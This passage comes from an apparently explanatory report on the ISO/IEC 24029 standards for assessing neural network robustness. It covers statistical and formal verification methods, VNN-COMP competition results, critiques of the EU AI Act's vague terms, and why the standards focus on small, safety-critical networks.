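- Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions beyond it, such as a speaker of Austrian German. Testing this does not mean that the system is suitable for Austria, but it tells users what to expect there.

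Out-of-domain robustness also covers a change in how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose the German system gets 90% of men's words right and 96% of women's. If half the speakers are men, its overall accuracy is 93%. If 80% are men, it falls to 91.2%, although no individual recording has become harder. A proof of local robustness could not reveal this drop, because such a proof covers only one input at a time.

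The draft would require developers to document the domain, the kind of robustness they are assessing, and their thresholds, with reasons. They would have to test each disturbance separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations, such as darkness with rain. While the system is in use, they would have to collect representative data regularly and check it against the same thresholds.

### Five ways to measure

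| Approach | What the assessor measures | How to use the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance drop | Difference between performance in expected and unexpected conditions | Robust if the drop is below a threshold |
| Targeted tests | Share of cases in which the network reacts wrongly to a known change | Robust if the share is below a threshold |
| Separability | Estimate of the smallest change that flips a decision | Comparing networks only |
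| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a property fails | Robust if the probability is below a critical level |
| Curvature analysis | How simple the shape of the network's outputs is | Comparing networks only |

The usual statistical test from Part 1 measures the drop in performance. If a network classifies 95% of clear pictures correctly and 91% of foggy ones, the drop is 4 percentage points, and the network passes with a threshold of 5. Because the test considers only the difference, a network that falls from 70% to 67% would also pass, while one that falls from 95% to 89% would fail, although it is more accurate in both conditions. ISO/IEC treats performance as a separate property, so a developer also needs a performance requirement.

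Although the standard covers statistical methods, its rule also compares the measured drop with the threshold without requiring a margin of error. If each test set contains 1,000 pictures, the true drop in the first example could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points, so the network has not clearly passed.

Targeted tests work like the metamorphic tests that CEA-List used in Confiance.ai. To test a system that classifies the sentiment of a text, an assessor can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typos, or add a web address at the end, and check that the classification stays the same. Adding a positive phrase should not greatly lower the system's confidence that the text is positive.

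The separability approach resembles the Lipschitz certificates from Toulouse, but it estimates the Lipschitz constant from samples, so it can overstate how much change the network withstands. ISO/IEC recommends against using it as an absolute measure.

### Estimating very rare failures

Statistical reliability engineering is the approach closest to formal verification. The assessor chooses a set of small changes to an input and estimates the probability that a random one breaks the property. The network is robust in this sense if that probability is below a threshold set beforehand.

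In the two-neuron example at the start of this report, about 0.6% of the inputs flipped the decision when each input could move by up to 0.07. The network would count as robust at a critical level of 1% but not at 0.1%. A formal method would refute the robustness property in both cases.

Plain random testing becomes expensive when the critical level is low. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, an assessor needs about three million tests without a single failure. Engineers who study rare events, such as the collapse of a structure, have a cheaper method called multilevel splitting. Applied to a picture, it works roughly like this:

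1. Make 1,000 random variations of the picture and measure how close each one is to flipping the decision.
2. Keep the 500 closest.
3. Replace the others with copies of those 500. Move each copy at random several times, but reject any move that takes it further from flipping than the cut-off.
4. Repeat until about half of the variations flip the decision.

Each round halves the share of variations that remain, so a failure that takes 20 rounds to reach has a probability of about 1 in 2^20, or one in a million. If each copy needs ten random moves per round, the whole procedure runs the network about 100,000 times instead of three million. It can still miss a failure confined to a small isolated region, because there are no near misses around it to guide the samples there.

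The ISO/IEC draft cites two papers for this approach. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), by the French researchers Karim Tit, Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset, treats local robustness as a statistical test and uses a simulation that generates rare failures. The other paper, from 2019, is by Stefan Webb and colleagues. The first citation shows that French research on rare events reached the draft.

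ISO/IEC says that statistical approaches of this kind are not sound, but can explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. "Explore" is an overstatement, since a sample can reach any region but covers almost none of it. Formal methods can be sound but may be incomplete, and ISO/IEC gives abstract interpretation as its example. The draft mentions this technique only here, although it had its own annex in Part 1.

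### French traces in Part 3

Only one of the ten research papers in the draft's bibliography is by the French team, and none comes from DEEL or presents a tool from Confiance.ai. The examples have also shifted from aircraft to speech, heart monitoring, social media posts and cars.

The draft addresses an old French concern, that a network's arithmetic may change when engineers move it to new hardware. ISO/IEC recommends using statistical methods to check the effect on robustness, and the check has to account for any reordering of numerical expressions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 gives 0, while 10^16 − 10^16 + 1 gives 1. Ioualalen, the editor, wrote his doctorate on such rounding errors and may well have suggested the passage, but the draft does not identify who did.

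Part 3 also keeps the four properties from Part 2, but is more cautious about two of them. Each relevance result holds for only one input, and generalising from it amplifies the bias of the people who interpret it. For reachability, ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods only when there are few possible outputs and enough sequences to cover them, because a sample of sequences can miss the one that leads to a crash.

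### Are the terms too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues, one of whom works at the French institute Inria, argue that neither the AI Act nor the planned standards specify how a provider should demonstrate robustness. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no metrics or thresholds. The Act leaves the detail to standards, and Part 1, the part Europe had adopted, gives only an overview.

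Under the usual definition, a model is robust when small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. Making this precise requires deciding which changes count as small and which output matters. It is better to require stable performance than stable raw output, but someone must then choose how to measure performance and how far it may fall. These choices depend on the use, so a system can be robust in one setting and not in another.

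Tamponi and colleagues therefore want every robustness claim to state the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". A filter that picks out safe videos for children needs stable precision, the share of selected videos that are safe. For a system that detects shoplifters, a shop may prefer stable recall, the share of shoplifters caught, and accept some false alarms. The relevant threats also vary by use, since attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but not necessarily for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

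They doubt that Part 3 will solve the problem, because it covers only neural networks and a single document is unlikely to cover such diverse settings. They propose general standards for principles and terms, sector standards that identify the relevant risks, and an open repository where providers can add methods and share experience. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also see a gap between the Act's legal terms and machine learning research.

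Neither committee appears to have answered *Lost in Vagueness* directly, but the draft of Part 3 addresses some of its criticism. A developer who follows the draft has to name the domain, the disturbances and a threshold, which specifies much of what robustness is "of" and "to". But the developer still chooses the numbers, so Tamponi and colleagues could fairly say that the risk of arbitrary choices remains. Under Bezombes' project on operational domains, assessors would likewise judge robustness only for conditions that the provider has defined.

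A general standard can reasonably omit numerical values, as Part 2 did, but the Commission also requested sector specifications where appropriate, and the pressure to finish the general standards leaves little time for them. French companies had said in the Hub France IA workshops that they wanted general and sector standards that fit together, and metrics that a small firm could apply.

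## Why the standards lean towards safety-critical systems and small networks

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 is meant for any AI developer who has to assess a neural network's robustness, and it sets no maximum network size, although the series can seem to be for aircraft, cars and other critical machines, and for networks far smaller than the ones behind chatbots. Its examples include the cameras of a self-driving car and a patient who moves slightly between two medical scans, and the domains it mentions include written language and program code. iTeh, a shop that sells the standard, advertises it for "safety-critical domains" such as autonomous driving, medical devices and industrial control, but that is the shop's wording.

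The text of the standards leans only mildly towards safety-critical systems. This shows in examples such as collision avoidance and engine faults, and in the inclusion of reachability, which matters most for machines that act on their surroundings. The lean towards small networks comes from how formal methods perform in practice. Even if they apply to every type of network, as ISO/IEC claims, they may still fail to reach a result on many of them.

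### What provers can handle in 2026

The best evidence on this is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools that began in 2020. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that all tools read the same file formats and run on hardware of equal cost, and that the teams fix their settings before they see the final tests. The competition has grown from 20 benchmarks in 2024 to 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Each benchmark is a set of related tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

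α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the latest competition against 12 other tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). PyRAT, the prover from the French institute CEA-List, came third. It also came third in 2025, out of seven ranked tools, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

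This table shows ten of the 2026 benchmarks. "Solved" means that the tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best tool | Solved by PyRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% | 100% |
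| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 100% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5%, or 100% on one doubtful claim | 35.0% |
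| Binarised traffic sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 80.0%, all counterexamples | 2.2% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generation network has about 900 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer, yet the tools did far better on the image generation benchmark. Only five of the image generation network's inputs vary, so a tool can split their ranges, which is impractical with the vision transformer's 3,072 inputs.

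The taxiing benchmark shows how researchers exploit this. The controller steers an aircraft from camera images, which would normally mean thousands of inputs. The researchers put a second network in front of it that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools then solved all 60 tasks, but the results only cover images the second network can generate.

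VGG-16, an image network from 2014, is the largest in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and PyRAT proved 15. The sample is small, and some properties let only one pixel change while others let the whole picture vary. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes. Hu and colleagues built larger Lipschitz networks, with one to two billion parameters, but designed them to be certifiable.

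The binarised networks did worst in the competition. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them. Part 2 presents these networks as a favourable case because an assessor can translate them exactly into a Boolean formula. A tool made specially for binarised networks might do better.

Proofs about images still take a lot of computation, even when developers train the networks to make proofs easier. One benchmark in the report by Ladner and colleagues uses six image networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with recent methods for this purpose. One of them classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% when each colour value may shift by two steps on the 256-level brightness scale. A network trained to withstand eight steps classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5%.

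Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. On one network it timed out on 1,433 images, which alone would take more than 16 days if run one after another.

### How far the proofs reach into language models

The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. Each colour value may change by one brightness step, and a tool has 100 seconds per picture. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed pictures whose robustness a simple method could already prove, so the scores describe the harder cases. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

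ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. These are hard to check because the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed pictures for which they could find one. ACT also incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks, for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its score on transformers may be genuine, but it is not yet a sound basis for a safety case. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to back its positive verdicts with a proof.

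Work on actual language models covers much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal bounds to attention scores in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. These scores determine how much weight the model gives to each part of the text, and the bounds hold for every input in a small neighbourhood of the one examined. Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on 768 numbers, so writing it out in full would take 768², or about 590,000, terms. The method computes the bounds without doing this, in about a second per sample.

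The tests covered GPT-2's first layer on five samples, and then its second layer. The guarantees concern attention inside a single layer, so they don't limit what the model writes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes GPT-2 as "production-scale", but it is small by 2026 standards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16, and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion. The gap may narrow. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT by the team behind the verification tool NeuralSAT. The paper's title describes the work as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

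Size is only part of the difficulty. If each word in a 20-word question has five acceptable variants, the question has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions, and testing a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years. A prover might cover them all at once, but someone would first have to specify what should stay the same. Requiring identical output would be wrong because a chatbot can give the right answer in many different words, and nobody has a formula for whether two answers mean the same thing.

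The competition's sentence classification benchmark, safeNLP, avoids both problems by verifying only a small component. It concerns two kinds of message that a chatbot should recognise: questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and requests for medical advice. The designers proceeded as follows:

1. Take a sentence and produce variations of it, with typos, changed words and paraphrases.
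2. Use a language model to turn each variation into a list of numbers, so that it becomes a point in a space with 30 dimensions.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points.
4. Ask the prover whether a small network puts everything in the box in the right class.

The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. Each proof covers a network of 4,000 parameters but not the much larger language model that produces the points. A new paraphrase can also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

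### Before and after ChatGPT

Timing is the simplest explanation for this focus. SC 42 started work on Part 2 in 2020, and the main vote on the draft closed on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then SC 42 had fixed the structure and could change only the details.

However, the drafters knew about transformers and gave them their own clause. Timing also can't explain Part 3, which SC 42 registered in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Its December 2025 draft still concentrates on systems for tasks with a fairly clear right answer, such as speech transcription and heart monitoring.

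SC 42 responded to generative AI through a different project. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) records a vote of 23 to 6, with 11 abstentions, in favour of launching a proposal on managing the risks of generative AI. David Filip convened Working Group 3, which also writes the robustness series. The members therefore had the chance to address language models and chose to treat them as a risk management question.

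### Companies with money and staff

Aircraft makers, carmakers, energy companies and defence firms took part in much of the French research as members of DEEL and Confiance.ai. They have stronger reasons to pay for proof than a company that recommends films, because their errors can kill people and an authority can withhold approval. The needs of these industries plausibly influenced which examples the drafters of the standards had in mind.

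Their presence in SC 42's drafting is harder to establish. Aircraft makers had less reason to attend because they were writing their own standard, and attendance at meetings on robustness was poor in at least one period. Working Group 3 held 41 teleconferences between April and October 2024, including two about Part 3, six about human oversight and five about ethics. The group cancelled two meetings on Part 3 for lack of contributions, and Filip asked for "more robust expert engagement". Industries eager to steer the series probably wouldn't have needed that reminder, although they may have cared more about Part 2. When few experts take part, the editor's own knowledge has more influence on the standard.

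Research suggests that money is a source of influence in European standards bodies. In her doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) finds that large multinationals are over-represented and hold significant influence in the European standards organisations. Among the JTC 21 experts she interviewed, those from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society often struggle to find the time and money, and many find the process frustrating.

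This only partly supports the industry explanation. The thesis covers Europe's own committees, and SC 42 may work differently. Multinationals also include software companies with no interest in aircraft, and the editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series runs a small firm.

Gornet's findings also suggest that a text written for critical industries would have turned out differently. She argues that standards organisations keep their documents general to avoid hard choices about values. She warns that the European trustworthiness framework, which includes the planned standard on robustness, may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series is more technical, but it too leaves the difficult choice of threshold to the developer. She recommends writing standards for particular uses, which could then contain precise requirements. If aircraft makers or carmakers had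 dictated Part 2, it would probably look more like such a standard.

### The editor and the French laboratories

Filip lists Arnault Ioualalen as the editor of all three parts, which confirms what Ioualalen's company, Numalis, says about his role. His training in abstract interpretation explains well why the series has a separate standard for proof, and why SC 42 wrote it before the standard on statistics.

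The French background may also explain why the series covers only neural networks. Other projects in Working Group 3, such as those on transparency, human oversight and controllability, concern AI systems in general. In 2024 Filip still listed robustness of AI, "as opposed to NN only", among the subjects the group had yet to cover. A preliminary project, 24029-5, was to examine whether the methodology applies to other AI algorithms, but that October the group decided that the proposal needed more work. Drafters who started from the needs of banks or insurers would probably have included decision trees from the beginning. But researchers had found the most striking failures of robustness in neural networks, so another editor might have made the same choice.

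The main advantage of abstract interpretation over exact solvers is that it still gives some answer when a network is large, so a background in it does not explain the standards' lean towards small networks. Specialists in exact solvers would probably have written a standard with even smaller networks in mind.

The field has also moved towards methods that suit the French approach. α,β-CROWN bounds the output between linear functions of the inputs, much as an abstract interpreter would, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Part 2 already cites its forerunner, CROWN. PyRAT was one of only five tools that incurred no penalty in the competition's main track, a record that parallels the caution of flight software engineers.

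Expertise in verification was scarce when SC 42 began, which may have helped a small French company take the lead, but it is less scarce now. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in 2026 and scored 2,279 points in the main track, against 1,814 for PyRAT, which the CEA has developed since 2019.

### Limits that would bind any author

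Teams from the United States, Germany, Britain, Australia, India and France all entered tools in 2026, and none of the tools can prove that a large language model is robust. A different editor could have changed how the standards describe the obstacles but could not have removed them. If the method is proof, the mathematics explains almost all of the lean towards small networks. It doesn't explain the decision to start with proof, because statistical tests only need to run the network and so work on networks of any size.

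Some critical systems also suit mathematical proof, such as aircraft controllers with few inputs and a well-defined task. But many systems that put nobody in danger suit it just as well. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 tasks on networks that help run databases and video streaming, with up to 37 million parameters. The tasks check, for example, that a network's prediction error stays within a bound, or that a larger input gives a larger output. α,β-CROWN also solved all 150 tasks on networks that classify malware.

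The drafters of Part 2 used aircraft, engines and cars to illustrate provable properties. They could have used a neural network for databases, which researchers had proposed by 2018. The choice need not reflect French influence, since collision avoidance was also the usual test case in American research. But the mathematics did not require these examples, and the most likely reason for them is the industries around the verification researchers, in France and elsewhere.
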